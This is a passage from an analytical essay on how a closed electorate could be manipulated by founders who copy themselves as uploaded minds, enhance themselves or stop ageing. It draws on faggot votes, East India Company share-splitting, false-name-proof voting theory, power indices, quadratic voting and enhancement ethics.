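The other founders would probably respond by copying themselves too. Stone suggests that rival AIs might also multiply in huge numbers to vote against the candidate. In the settlement, the 800 opponents need only two copies of their own to beat the faction and its 601 copies, by 802 votes to 801. The faction can then make two more. If both sides instead double in every round, the faction keeps the fifth of the vote that it started with, and both sides have to pay for the hardware.

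Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Copying leaves both sides poorer than if nobody copied, but a side that stops while the other continues will lose, so it makes sense for each side to copy.

The result is a stalemate only if everyone starts together and keeps the same pace. If the 800 start doubling only after the faction has doubled three times, the faction has two-thirds of the vote and keeps that share as long as both sides keep doubling at the same pace. If two-thirds of the votes can amend the charter, the faction could also end the race by banning further copying or striking its opponents off the roster. The founders therefore cannot safely wait to see whether anyone else starts copying themselves.

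Some founders would refuse to copy themselves, from principle or distaste, and their share of the vote would shrink. If each copy had a vote, and 100 founders doubled their number every year while 900 never copied themselves, the first group would have 1,600 votes after four years, or 64% of the total. The electorate would increasingly represent people who like making copies. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would override the values of existing electorates in favour of "whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run".

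A large side may also struggle to keep up with a smaller side's copying. A founder pays the full cost of her copy, but everyone who shares her politics benefits, so each of the 800 has a reason to leave the copying to others. A disciplined faction of 200 could more easily make every member contribute.

If every copy costs the same and can vote, a founder with a hundred times her neighbour's budget can buy a hundred times as many votes. Her advantage would be smaller if copies earned more than they cost to run, because a poor founder could then use their earnings to pay for more copies, but a rich founder would still start with more. Schwitzgebel suggests that half of an AI person's money should probably go to her duplicate. If a billionaire made a million copies and the money were divided equally, she and each copy would have about $1,000. This would do little to deter a founder who wanted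 votes, because the copies could pool their money for a campaign and reunite the fortune by merging.

### Why the closure leaves this route open

The closure stops outsiders from manufacturing a majority, but a founder's copies can claim to be existing members. The biology rule denies uploaded copies the vote but doesn't settle whether a biological duplicate could vote. The roster rule gives full protection only if officials refuse to give each successor a separate vote. If they follow Lewis's view that East and West were both founders all along, every new copy is already on the roster.

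A closed electorate is also small, so a faction needs fewer copies to control it. Stone's candidate needs 250 million copies, whereas the faction in the settlement needs 601. In an open electorate, children and immigrants would keep joining the roll and might outvote the copies, but the settlement has permanently excluded these new voters.

This kind of manipulation only partly fits the most thorough classification available. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys the ways people could bias AI systems designed to follow the combined values of a society. It sorts manipulations by whether they affect standing (who counts as a member), measurement (how the system learns what members value) or aggregation (how it combines their values). It also separates manipulating a system's design from manipulating a system already in use. Gerrymandering,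 for instance, manipulates the design of aggregation.

Baum's main example of manipulating standing in a working system is killing rivals, which shrinks the population. But he also discusses influencing which new members come into existence, citing forced sterilisation in many countries and Israel's fertility policy, which aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority. He adds that if AI systems had standing, someone could mass-produce them by copying software onto new hardware. His classification therefore also covers enlarging the population, but he describes this as creating new moral subjects. He does not discuss existing members who multiply themselves, and the settlement's closure does not address them either.

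The faction of 200 would need either 601 copies or 601 killings to get a majority, and either 1,400 copies or 700 killings to get two-thirds. Baum expects the general prohibition on murder to limit killing, but a charter written for ordinary humans would contain no comparable prohibition on copying.

The founders would have to prohibit copying for votes before anyone did it, because they could not rely on a later vote to condemn it. One of Baum's tests for a bad manipulation is whether the existing process of collective choice opposes it. Once the copies can vote, they are part of that process, and they would presumably approve of the copying that produced them.

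### Votes made from land

Wealthy people have created extra voters before, in places where the right to vote depended on property. In Britain, an owner could divide a title among friends and relatives so that each held just enough to qualify. Their votes were called faggot votes; "faggot" also meant a man added to a military muster roll to make up the numbers.

The English Parliament tried to stop the practice with the *Parliamentary Elections Act 1695*, which voided any transfer of land or houses made "in order to multiply Voices" and allowed only one vote for each house. The one-vote limit works like a vote-sharing rule, with a house in place of a founder. The ban on transfers is harder to enforce because it depends on why the owner made them.

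Enforcement could be difficult, as it was in Scotland, which had its own election law. A county voter there needed land of a certain value held directly from the Crown. According to Adam's *View of the Political State of Scotland in the Last Century* (1887), a voter could also qualify with a "superiority", the position of feudal lord over land that someone else might own and use. A landowner could therefore make friends into voters by giving them superiorities, and still keep the land.

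Parliament made new holders wait a year after registering their title before they could join the roll. People had multiplied votes by dividing the "old extent", a medieval valuation of their land, so in 1743 Parliament refused to recognise any division made since September 1681. But far more voters qualified under a newer valuation than under the old one.

Political managers kept counting the votes that landowners could manufacture. In 1788, the Whig opposition had a confidential report, later edited by Adam, on all 2,662 county voters in Scotland. For the counties of Dumbarton and Renfrew, it lists how many votes each freeholder had made and how many more he could make.

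Judges had trouble telling sham, or "nominal", votes from votes based on small estates. In 1787 the freeholders of Fife rejected a Mr Lindsay as a nominal voter. The next year, in *Henry Lindsay v. William Drysdale*, the Court of Session held that an estate's trifling value did not prove a vote nominal unless something pointed to a hidden trust. Time limits also protected sham voters. In *Alexander Milne v Freeholders of Aberdeenshire* (1791), the Court of Session was willing to hear a challenge after a four-month limit, but its decision was overturned on appeal.

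By the early nineteenth century, people were openly buying these votes. *Scottish Electoral Politics* records that a naval lieutenant who wanted promotion paid £1,560 for one in 1816. In 1820, according to Hansard, a Mr Hume told the House of Commons that eighteen of one county's twenty votes were superiorities entirely detached from the land.

The Reform Act of 1832 had more effect than any earlier remedy, mainly because it created so many genuine voters. *‘a distant and whiggish country’*, a history of Scottish Conservatism, says the Scottish electorate rose from 4,239 to 65,000. Party agents still made fictitious votes, but each one counted for much less. The history describes the Conservatives' failure to find a substitute for these votes as their most serious long-term electoral problem. They fell from 22 Scottish seats in 1841 to nine in 1847, although a split over the Corn Laws and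 a schism in the Church of Scotland also hurt them. The settlement could not use the same remedy, because it has promised never to admit new voters.

The practice continued even after the electorate grew. In 1837, according to Hansard, a speaker reminded the Commons that reform was supposed to mean that "fictitious qualifications should never more be heard of". An MP explained the newer method in 1869, in Hansard's *motion for a return*. An income of £10 a year from land for life was enough for a county vote, so owners kept the property and granted several people nominal life interests worth £10 a year each.

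The best-known contest was in the Scottish county of Midlothian, where the former prime minister William Gladstone stood as a Liberal in 1880. That February, The Spectator repeated a newspaper report that the Conservatives had created 260 faggot votes to keep him out. One MP gave his two brothers a life interest in a field beside his mansion. Fifteen people from as far away as London and Lincolnshire jointly bought houses in Dalkeith, and a clergyman from South Devon acquired "a shop and back apartment". The Spectator warned that the contest could come down to two or three wealthy people, and said the Liberals were threatening reprisals or already carrying them out. It is unclear whether the Liberals had begun earlier. In *Faggot-Votes in Midlothian* (Richardson, 1879), the secretary of the local Liberal association denied that they had, but the editor replied that his information came from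 an eminent Scottish Liberal.

Gladstone won by 1,579 votes to 1,368, according to UK Parliament's *UK general election results 1832 - 2019*. If the report was right and all 260 voted Conservative, they cut his majority from 471 to 211, so the Conservatives had created a little over half the votes they needed to win. Four years later, Parliament largely closed the loophole. The Representation of the People Act 1884 generally let only one of several joint owners vote and ended most votes based on a charge on somebody else's land. It also gave the vote to ordinary householders in the counties, which diluted the remaining artificial votes.

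### Votes made from shares

The East India Company, which ruled much of Bengal by the 1760s, had a similar problem. Its highest authority was the General Court, an assembly of shareholders that elected the directors. Bowen (1991) explains in *The ‘Little Parliament’* that before 1773 anyone with at least £500 of stock could vote. A larger holding gave no extra votes, so a rich shareholder could gain them only by "splitting", which meant transferring £500 blocks to people who would vote as instructed. Someone with £10,000 of stock could turn one vote into twenty this way.

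Robert Clive, the general who had conquered Bengal for the company, spent £100,000 on stock and divided it among nominees. That would have bought 200 votes at face value, although stock usually sold for more. For comparison, Bowen counts 2,826 stock accounts in March 1773.

In 1767 Parliament required shareholders to hold their stock for six months before voting with it. This stopped people from borrowing shares for a few days around an election. It also made splitting riskier, because nominees had to hold the shares for longer, but it did not stop it. Before the 1769 election, a syndicate that included Laurence Sulivan borrowed a large quantity of stock at an inflated price to split for votes. Bad news from India then caused the price to fall sharply, and the syndicate could not meet its debts.

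The Regulating Act of 1773 went further. It doubled the minimum holding to £1,000, so each vote made by splitting required at least twice as much stock, and it doubled the waiting period to a year. It also gave larger shareholders two votes for £3,000, three for £6,000 and four for £10,000. But because this scale gave large holdings fewer votes per pound, an owner of £10,000 could still turn four votes into ten by dividing the stock among nominees. The Act also took the vote from anyone with between £500 and £1,000 of stock, including honest small investors.

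### Nominees, copies and loyalty

A nominee was a separate person from the start and could defect. Until the secret ballot was introduced in 1872, a landowner could check how his nominees had voted, because officials recorded each voter's choice in a poll book, according to ECPPEC, a research project on eighteenth-century elections. The Midlothian nominees of 1880 could have voted for Gladstone without anyone finding out. The Conservatives had to rely on family loyalty and shared politics, which may explain why an MP chose his own brothers as nominees.

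A new copy is more reliable than a brother, because it begins with its maker's opinions. How long it stays reliable depends partly on what the maker wants. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying an AI with non-indexical goals, which don't refer to whoever holds them, produces a population with identical motives. If Boris wants lower taxes, all his copies do too, but if he wants to be mayor, each copy wants to be mayor itself. Stone's candidate has this problem, though Stone does not mention it, because all 250 million copies inherited the candidate's ambition to be president.

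Temporary copies may also want something their maker does not. Hanson has imagined people making a thousand duplicates who think over a decision and then cease to exist. Schwitzgebel asks whether the duplicates would feel despair, indifference or relief. If a founder planned to delete 601 copies after the election and the copies despaired, they could join the opposition and vote for a law against deleting copies. Merging would be safer for the founder, since each copy could expect its memories to survive.

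Defection raises the number of copies a faction needs, but not always by much. If a fraction *d* of the copies votes with the other side, the faction needs more than (*N* − 2*f*)/(1 − 2*d*) copies for a majority. The 200 would need 751 if a tenth defected, 1,201 if a quarter did, and 3,001 if 40% did. If half or more defect, no number is enough. A waiting period therefore gives some protection by letting copies drift apart, but a faction can compensate by making more copies unless the drift is very large or copying is expensive.

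A founder could also run several versions of themselves, see which stayed loyal, and copy only those. Bostrom and Shulman note that a population of copies would provide plenty of data for predicting how its members behave. But because the copies would be so similar, the founder's enemies could experiment on a stolen one until they found a way to change its mind, then use the same method on the rest. Baum similarly worries that a single cyberattack could alter the values of many mass-produced minds. A faction of 200 humans and 601 identical copies could lose most of its votes this way in an afternoon, whereas a landowner with 601 nominees could not.

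The analogy also fails for the remedy. If Parliament had struck the Devon clergyman off the Midlothian roll, he would have lost only a vote in a county where he did not live. A copy of a founder lives in the settlement and has to obey its laws, so removing its vote would leave it with no say in them.

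## Voting systems that withstand duplicated voters

The settlement could look for a way of counting votes that makes extra votes useless, instead of dividing or removing copies' votes. Officials would then not need to identify the copies. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem since the early 2000s, mainly for online polls and auctions, where one person can open many email accounts. They call a voting system false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting under several identities.

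Majority voting does not withstand duplicated voters. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example in which one voter prefers A and two prefer B, so the first voter can win by voting three times. Drawing one ballot at random and following it fails too, because each copy adds a ballot to the draw. With 601 copies, the faction of 200 founders would hold 801 of the 1,601 ballots.

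### Conitzer's theorem

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every system that passes the test and meets some basic standards of fairness. He considered systems that count all ballots alike and may use chance. They had to be false-name-proof even against someone whose extra ballots differ from one another, ensure that nobody gains by staying at home (participation), and treat all the options alike (neutrality).

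Only one family of systems meets these conditions. With some fixed probability, officials ignore the ballots and pick an option at random. Otherwise, they draw two options at random and check which one each voter prefers. If all the voters agree, that option wins. If even one disagrees, officials toss a coin between them.

The reason is easiest to see with two options. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the chance that A wins with *a* votes for A and *b* for B, and suppose A already has at least one supporter. Another vote for A cannot raise *p*, because the existing supporter would then cast it under a false name. It cannot lower *p* either, because a new supporter would then do better by not voting. So *p* is the same for any number of A's supporters above zero, and the same argument applies to B's. Every contested election therefore has the same odds as one vote against one, and neutrality makes those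 odds even.

With more than two options, it is hard to ensure even that voters report their preferences honestly. Conitzer and Yokoo cite a theorem by Allan Gibbard on voting systems that use chance and in which no one gains by misreporting their preferences. Few such systems exist beyond holding a majority vote between two randomly drawn options or adopting a randomly drawn voter's choice, and copies can exploit both methods.

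A false-name-proof system therefore hardly responds to the number of supporters. If 999 founders support a motion and one opposes it, it has a 50% chance of passing. If Boris alone supported a motion to give him the treasury, it would also have a 50% chance, and if he could propose it every week, he would have a 97% chance of getting it passed within five weeks. Adding options makes the problem worse. If there are ten and every founder ranks the same one first, it wins at most a fifth of the time, because it has to be one of the two that officials draw.

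The theorem is about one person with one set of preferences who controls several ballots. Copies fit this description as long as they share their maker's aims, even if they vote differently when instructed to. The theorem does not cover copies who have come to want different things. It also does not rule out vote-sharing, because officials who share out votes use the roster to work out whose copy is whose.

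### Vetoes and lists

The founders could avoid most of the coin tosses by giving up neutrality and favouring the status quo. For example, a motion could pass only if everyone who votes supports it. One opponent could then block it, so copies of that opponent would add nothing, and no number of supporting copies could override the veto.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, prove a general result for votes on lists of projects. They assume that whether a voter wants one project does not depend on which others go ahead. If every combination of projects must be possible, and nobody may gain by casting extra ballots or by not voting, then each project must go ahead either whenever at least one voter supports it or only when all of them do. The settlement could let any single founder put an item on the agenda and require unanimity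 to amend the charter, but neither threshold would suit an annual budget.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti also examine a weaker condition, under which nobody gains by repeating the same ballot. This suits newly made copies, who would vote alike anyway. If a system that doesn't use chance meets both this condition and participation, an extra identical ballot can neither improve the result for the person who repeats it nor worsen it for a like-minded voter who casts it. The result must therefore stay the same if voters are never indifferent between two outcomes. Even this weaker condition is incompatible with neutrality when voters may rank the options in any order.

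One system that meets the weaker condition for lists of projects counts each distinct list once, however many people submit it, and adopts any project that appears on more than half of those lists. Suppose some founders ask only for a school, the others ask only for a clinic, and Boris asks only for a road. Each project appears on one list out of three, so none goes ahead. Now suppose Boris has become three minds, who ask for "road", "road and school" and "road and clinic". The road appears on three lists out of five and goes ahead. Copies gain nothing by submitting identical lists, but they can still change the result by coordinating to submit different ones. The system also gives a list that 600 founders support the same weight as a list from one.

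### When every copy costs something

Conitzer's theorem assumes that extra votes are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) instead assume that a voter's first vote is free and each further one costs *c*, on a scale where winning is worth 1. For two options, they found the false-name-proof system that responds most to votes. A side with all the votes wins. Otherwise, a side that leads by *d* votes wins with probability 1/2 + *cd*, up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote in a contested election therefore adds at most *c* to the chance of winning and costs *c*, so a voter never gains by casting one.

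If *c* is 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65% chance of winning, two votes give 80%, three give 95%, and four make victory certain. If *c* is at least 0.5, the system is ordinary majority voting.

For a founder, *c* is the cost of making a copy and running it until it has voted, divided by the value of winning. If a copy costs $1,000 and a founder would pay $10,000 to win, *c* is 0.1 and a lead of five votes makes the result certain. If each of the 1,000 founders were equally likely to vote either way, about one motion in eight would be close enough for chance to affect the result. But if winning is worth $1 million to someone, *c* is 0.001, and the result is certain only with a lead of at least 500 votes, such as 750 to 250.

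Wagman and Conitzer prove that if voters form their preferences independently, the chance that this system picks the majority's choice approaches 100% as the electorate grows. A large electorate usually produces a lead of many votes, while the lead needed for certainty stays at 1/(2*c*). This result is of little use to a closed franchise because the number of founders never grows.

The system is safe only if no founder can buy a vote for less than *c*. Officials would have to base *c* on the cheapest copy that anyone could make and on the founder with the most to gain. Copies might also get cheaper as a founder makes more, since one scan is enough for all of them. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extends the analysis to arbitrary costs of this kind. By Hanson's cost estimate, a copy whose only job is to vote could run slowly and cost very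 little. If a copy earned enough to cover its own expenses, it would cost the founder nothing, and the settlement would have to go back to tossing coins.

A registration fee could raise *c*, the cost of each extra vote, but officials would have to know which registrations were extra. If they charged for every vote, including the first, some founders would stay home to save the money.

Founders can also share the cost of copies. Suppose each extra vote costs *c* = 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each. If A's two supporters each add a vote, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each of them gains 0.30 and pays 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer worked out the most responsive system that withstands such groups, and it follows the majority much less closely than the system that withstands only individuals acting alone. With *c* at 0.1, a majority of 600 to 400 is certain to win under the individual-proof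 system but has only about a 54% chance under the group-proof one. In a very large electorate with the same *c*, if each voter's chance of preferring A is between one-third and two-thirds, the group-proof system picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time. The settlement would need the group-proof system, because a faction of 200 could easily share the cost of copies.

Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer assume in *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* that an election's designer can limit false names but not eliminate them. The designer would want a high probability of the correct outcome and a statistical method for evaluating the result. For the settlement, this could mean treating a narrow result as inconclusive and voting again.

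### The bargaining power of a divided vote

Vote-sharing keeps the total number of votes fixed, but a founder can still gain bargaining power by dividing. The usual measure of this power is the Shapley–Shubik index. If voters join a coalition one at a time, a voter's index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter brings the coalition to a winning total.

Suppose Alma, Boris and Carla form a committee that must be unanimous. Whoever joins last decides the result, and each member is last in a third of the possible orders, so each has an index of 1/3. Boris then becomes two members, East and West, with half a vote each. Each of the four members is now last in a quarter of the orders, so East and West together have an index of 1/2. Alma and Carla each fall from 1/3 to 1/4, although each still has a full vote.

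Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) give this example with different numbers in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, and also show that the same split can reduce a voter's power or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on how many of the committee's three votes a decision needs.

| Votes needed, out of 3 | Boris's index before dividing | East and West's combined index |
|---|---|---|
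| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2.5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When a decision needs 2.5 votes, Alma and Carla can each block it alone, as Boris could before he divided. But the committee can now reach 2.5 votes without East or West, as long as the other joins. One of them tips the result only by joining third, with the other last, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders.

Aziz and colleagues prove limits on how much a voter's power can change when that voter splits in two. If there were *n* voters before the split, the pair's combined index is between 2/(*n* + 1) and 2*n*/(*n* + 1) times the original voter's, so it never doubles. With three voters, these limits are 1/2 and 3/2, and the committee reaches both. With 1,000 voters, a founder could almost double their power or lose 99.8% of it.

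These extremes occur when a decision needs unanimous or nearly unanimous support. For an ordinary motion that needs more than half of the settlement's 1,000 votes, dividing hardly matters. The pair's combined index is 1/1,001, compared with 1/1,000 for an undivided founder. The founders should therefore worry most about small committees and decisions that require everyone's consent.

Making more copies does not always help. In another example from Aziz and colleagues, two voters have five votes each and a decision needs six, so each has a power index of 1/2. If one of them splits into five voters with one vote each, the five together have only 1/6, because the other voter needs just one of them to reach six. Checking whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But in randomly generated games with unequal weights, a simple search found a profitable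 split more than 95% of the time, although fewer than 40% of all possible splits were profitable.

Founders who do not divide their vote can also gain when others divide theirs. Suppose Alma has one vote and Boris's vote is split equally among ten copies. If somebody deletes one copy and its share lapses, Alma has 10/19 of the remaining votes. She wins every time, so she has all the power. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, prove that this is close to the worst case. If the smallest voters have one unit of weight each and the others have larger whole numbers of units, the larger voters' combined power index is never more than twice their share of the votes. There is no similar lower limit, so their combined power can be far below their share.

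Splitting into East and West raises Boris's index from 1/3 to 1/2, but if the two always vote together, they can block exactly what Boris could block alone. Gafni and colleagues note that splitting may therefore not change a voter's influence over decisions, but can change how much money or favour the voter can extract for their support. If the committee is sharing out a grant and each member demands a price for consenting, East and West can make two demands. The gain depends on the copies bargaining separately and then pooling what they get.

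A joint vote would prevent this if the other members treated Boris's copies as one party. The committee could also divide the grant by lines on the roster, however many minds are on each. Conitzer and Yokoo discuss a similar remedy, rewarding the resources people contribute instead of the people themselves. They warn that somebody with several resources may then gain by hiding one. Suppose a merged mind holds Alma's and Boris's votes, and a decision needs Carla's vote and at least one of those two. By the Shapley–Shubik index, Alma's and Boris's lines are worth 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. If the merged mind gives up Alma's line, Boris's becomes essential and is worth 1/2.

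### Quadratic voting

Dividing a founder's voting budget can be riskier than dividing a vote. In quadratic voting, each person gets a budget of credits and can cast several votes on the same motion, but *v* votes cost *v*² credits. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 more, and the tenth 19 more. People who care strongly about a motion can have more influence on it, but the rising price makes it expensive for anyone to dominate.

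A founder with 100 credits can buy 10 votes. If the founder becomes ten copies who share the credits equally, each has 10 credits and can buy √10, or about 3.16, votes. Together they can buy about 31.6 votes with the same 100 credits, because each copy buys only the first few votes, which cost the least. In general, dividing a budget equally among *n* copies multiplies the votes it can buy by √*n*, so a hundred copies with one credit each could buy 100 votes.

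This gain requires the copies to agree. If six of the ten vote one way and four the other, their net effect is about 6.3 votes, less than the 10 that an undivided founder could cast. At least seven must agree for the group to have more influence than before. Newly made copies would nearly always agree to that extent.

To remove the gain, the settlement could divide the credits by *n*² instead of *n*. Each of the ten copies would get one credit, enough to buy one vote, so together they would have 10. But if only one copy cared about a motion, it could cast only one vote, while an uncopied founder who cared as much could cast 10. A better solution is to give the copies one budget and charge for their combined votes, so that 10 votes cost 100 credits whichever copies cast them. Officials would then need to know which copies came from the same founder, and the copies would need a way to share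 their budget.

### When an extra supporter hurts

Under some voting systems, an extra voter who agrees with a founder can make the result worse for both of them. This is called the twins paradox, and it is closely related to the no-show paradox, in which a voter would have got a better result by not voting.

Suppose thirteen founders choose between a clinic, a school and a road, and each copy gets a full vote. If one option would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, it is the Condorcet winner and is chosen. Otherwise, each ballot gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, and the option with the most points wins.

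| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boris | Clinic | School | Road |
| 4 others | Clinic | Road | School |
| 5 others | School | Clinic | Road |
| 3 others | Road | School | Clinic |

The school beats the clinic by 8 to 5, the clinic beats the road by 10 to 3, and the road beats the school by 7 to 6. There is no Condorcet winner, so the option with the most points wins. That is the clinic, Boris's first choice, with 15 points to the school's 14 and the road's 10.

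Boris now makes two copies, who rank the options as he does. If only one copy votes, the school and the road tie at 7 each, and the clinic still wins on points. If both vote, the school beats the road and still beats the clinic, each by 8 to 7. The school is now the Condorcet winner, so Boris and his copies lose the clinic because the second copy also voted for it.

Breaking the original deadlock differently would not always help. *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* (Moulin 1988) shows that, with four or more options and enough voters, every system that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one is sometimes subject to the no-show paradox. *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* (Duddy 2014) proves that, if voters may also rank options as equal and there are at least four options, every such system sometimes makes an option lose because of a ballot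 that ranks it first, and sometimes makes an option win because of a ballot that ranks it last.

The paradox is a poor defence against copying, because a founder who can predict the other ballots can stop a copy from voting when its ballot would backfire. Honest neighbours who happen to agree may still hurt one another by accident. Deciding by points alone would avoid the paradox, since each extra ballot that ranks the clinic first improves its position against every rival, but each copy would help Boris for the same reason.

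## Founders who enhance themselves or merge with AI

David and Carla would pass every check against duplicated voters, since each is still one voter with one ballot. But David's treatments have stopped his ageing and raised his intelligence, and similar treatments could change what he wants. Carla relies more each year on an AI system connected to her brain. Both may gain power even though neither has gained an extra vote, and their neighbours may start to doubt that David and Carla are still the people who signed the charter.

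### When founders stop dying

If 2% of the founders died each year, only about 133 of the 1,000 would be left after a century. If everyone took David's treatment, accidents, violence and some diseases would still kill a few. If these killed one founder in a thousand each year, roughly the current annual risk of death for an American in their twenties, about 905 founders would be alive after a century and 606 after five hundred years.

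The charter's effect would be very different even though nobody had amended it. The founders agreed to a closed roster that they expected to last about a lifetime, after which people born in the settlement could expect to govern it. If the founders never aged, Boris's daughter and her grandchildren would all live under laws made by the same thousand people.

The imbalance is greater if only some founders take the treatment, and whoever decides who gets it also decides who will govern. Suppose 100 founders stop ageing while the other 900 continue to die at 2% a year. After about 115 years, the 100 are in the majority. A faction of 200 that kept the treatment to itself would outnumber everyone else in about 73 years, without making the 601 copies it would otherwise need. If David alone took it, he could expect to be the last voter after about 340 years. He would then rule alone if a majority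 of the surviving founders were enough to pass a motion.

One clear merit of ageless voters is that they will still be there when a two-hundred-year debt falls due. The founders also promised one another a permanent vote, with no exception for people who lived unusually long. However, Bostrom and Shulman advise societies against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially changes that could remove the will to reverse them. They are writing mainly about changes to minds, but a closed franchise has a similar problem, since only the people who benefit from it can vote to end it.

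An expiry date eighty years after the signing would deal with this by making the closure last about as long as the founders expected. But the founders could vote to extend it, and an ageless majority probably would. *Human Enhancements and Voting* (Blodgett-Ford, 2021) argues that people who had no part in designing a system of government should periodically get the chance to redesign and ratify it. Under that rule, the settlement's younger residents would have to approve any extension, so the founders would have to let them vote at least once.

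### Greater intelligence and edited motives

If David becomes more intelligent, he still has one vote, but he can more easily persuade others to vote with him. Suppose 450 of the other 999 founders support his motion and 549 oppose it. If he persuades one in ten opponents, 55 people switch and the motion passes with 506 votes, including his own. If he persuaded nobody, he would need 99 copies of himself, each with a full vote, to get a majority.

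Rules about who is on the roll can't limit this kind of power. Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of speech will need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in that area, much as campaign finance laws restrict what billionaires can do. By the same reasoning, the settlement could limit David's speaking time before a vote, or how many founders he may lobby in private. But it would then hear less from the founder most likely to notice a mistake in the budget.

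Changes to a founder's motives are harder for a closed electorate to accept. The founders agreed to share power permanently with particular people whose temperament and loyalties they knew, and a treatment could quickly replace those loyalties. Bostrom and Shulman expect technology to give people fairly fine control over human motivation. They think it could help people break unwanted habits and keep promises. But they also expect employers, religious authorities, political movements and friends to pressure people to use it, and they worry most about pressure to adopt extreme loyalty to a faction.

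Such edits would make bribery dependable even with a secret ballot. If the seller accepts an edit that makes her want what the buyer wants, the buyer doesn't need to check how she voted. The faction of 200 would also need only 301 converts for a majority, compared with 601 copies, because each convert adds a vote to the faction and removes one from the other side.

Ordinary persuasion also changes people's motives, and no democracy takes away people's votes for changing their minds. A fair rule would therefore have to depend on how a founder's motives changed, not on what they became. Asking the founder afterwards whether they approve of the change is not enough. As Bostrom and Shulman point out, someone may fail to foresee the drawbacks of a change and then be unwilling to undo it, because their new motives give them a reason to keep it.

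### Whether equal votes depend on equal ability

Even if nobody edits their motives, a large enough gap in ability might threaten equal rights. Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence* quotes a book chapter by the philosopher Daniel Wikler, who argues that competence depends partly on a person's surroundings. People with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on certain farms but not in a city, because the majority has arranged city life to suit itself. Humane governments then restrict their rights to protect them. Wikler concludes that people with enhanced intelligence would be entitled to treat today's normal adults the same way.

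The argument's premises are that a society may restrict the rights of people who cannot live safely in it, and that the enhanced, even without being cruel, could build a society in which ordinary people cannot. Suppose 600 founders follow David's example and rewrite the settlement's contracts in a notation they can read in minutes. The other 400 begin to sign away their homes by mistake. The assembly appoints guardians to take charge of their money, and somebody asks why people who cannot manage a lease should vote on the budget.

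The philosopher Allen Buchanan's account of moral status offers a reply. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, explains that Buchanan treats being a person as a threshold. Everyone who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer to them in turn has the same moral status. Unlike wealth, which grows with every addition of money, this status doesn't rise as those abilities improve. On this account, David reasons better than his neighbours but has the same moral status, because they are all above the threshold.

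Agar disagrees with Buchanan and thinks the threshold may be weak, meaning that moderate differences above it do not matter but very large ones might. Similarly, a language school puts students of varying ability in one intermediate class but also has an advanced class. The equality of all existing people is consistent with either kind of threshold, because nobody has yet gone far beyond the human range.

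Buchanan finds a higher status unconvincing as long as nobody can say what it would require. Agar replies that ordinary people should expect to be unable to say, because if they fully understood the reasoning that conferred the status, they could do it themselves and would already have the status. He suggests deferring to sincere beings with much better minds, just as he takes better mathematicians' word that 0.999… equals 1. This would be a dangerous rule for an assembly. Unlike the mathematicians, David would gain a great deal if his neighbours believed that he outranked them, and they could check neither his reasoning nor his sincerity. Agar himself concludes that creating such beings would be wrong, because their needs would take precedence over everyone else's. That supports limiting enhancement rather than giving enhanced people extra votes.

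Buchanan's threshold does not fully answer Wikler, though, because moral status and legal competence differ. A patient with dementia has the same moral status as her doctor but may lose control of her bank account. Even if the threshold for being a person never moves, the ability needed to take part in politics can rise beyond what most people have. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, counts this as one way enhancement could harm others. Most people think adults may run institutions that children and some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand. By the same reasoning, people with far greater abilities might be entitled to introduce arrangements that exclude everybody else.

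Douglas adds that competition may push people into enhancements they do not want, so some of the 400 might enhance themselves only to keep up with David. He does not think these harms obviously settle the matter, because enhancement could also benefit the unenhanced by speeding up science and helping with threats such as pandemics.

Gentzel's *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* argues against Wikler that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of the incompetent for their own good, but does not let the enhanced restrict the liberties of the normal. This argument works only if competence has a fixed meaning, and Wikler's example of the farm and the city suggests that it does not. The settlement could fix that meaning by writing into the charter that no founder loses the vote for lack of ability. It could also require every motion to have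 a summary that a randomly chosen panel of unenhanced founders can explain in their own words. David would then have to live under simpler laws than he could design. If amendments need two-thirds of the votes, 334 votes are enough to block one, so the 400 can prevent the others from removing these protections.

The charter would have to protect people's ability to vote as well as their legal right to do so. Blodgett-Ford describes how ordinary people could keep the right but lose the ability. If most voters had implants, officials might save on printing by replacing the written summary of a ballot question with a code that implants can read. Blodgett-Ford also expects a majority to deny the vote to anyone whose enhancements make them look inhuman, based on the long exclusion of Black Americans, Native Americans and women.

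Blodgett-Ford proposes rewriting the article on elections in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to begin, "The will of all beings shall be the basis of the authority of government." Everything alive or conscious, including animals, plants and AI, would have an equal vote, and representatives would vote on behalf of those that cannot vote themselves. Voters would not have to show reason or dignity, because people in power have often used such tests as pretexts for exclusion. The plan would give the representatives enormous power. A meadow holds more plants than the settlement has founders, so whoever voted on behalf of those plants would outvote all the founders.

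The article's criticism of narrower rules is more useful. Blodgett-Ford considers giving the vote only to beings who were once unenhanced humans or descend from them, and finds this uncomfortably close to the "grandfather clauses" that some American states adopted after the Civil War. Those states imposed literacy tests but exempted the descendants of men who could vote before 1867. The founders have a different motive, but the roster rule works similarly, because it makes the vote depend on who held it at an earlier date. It is also narrower, because it excludes the founders' descendants.

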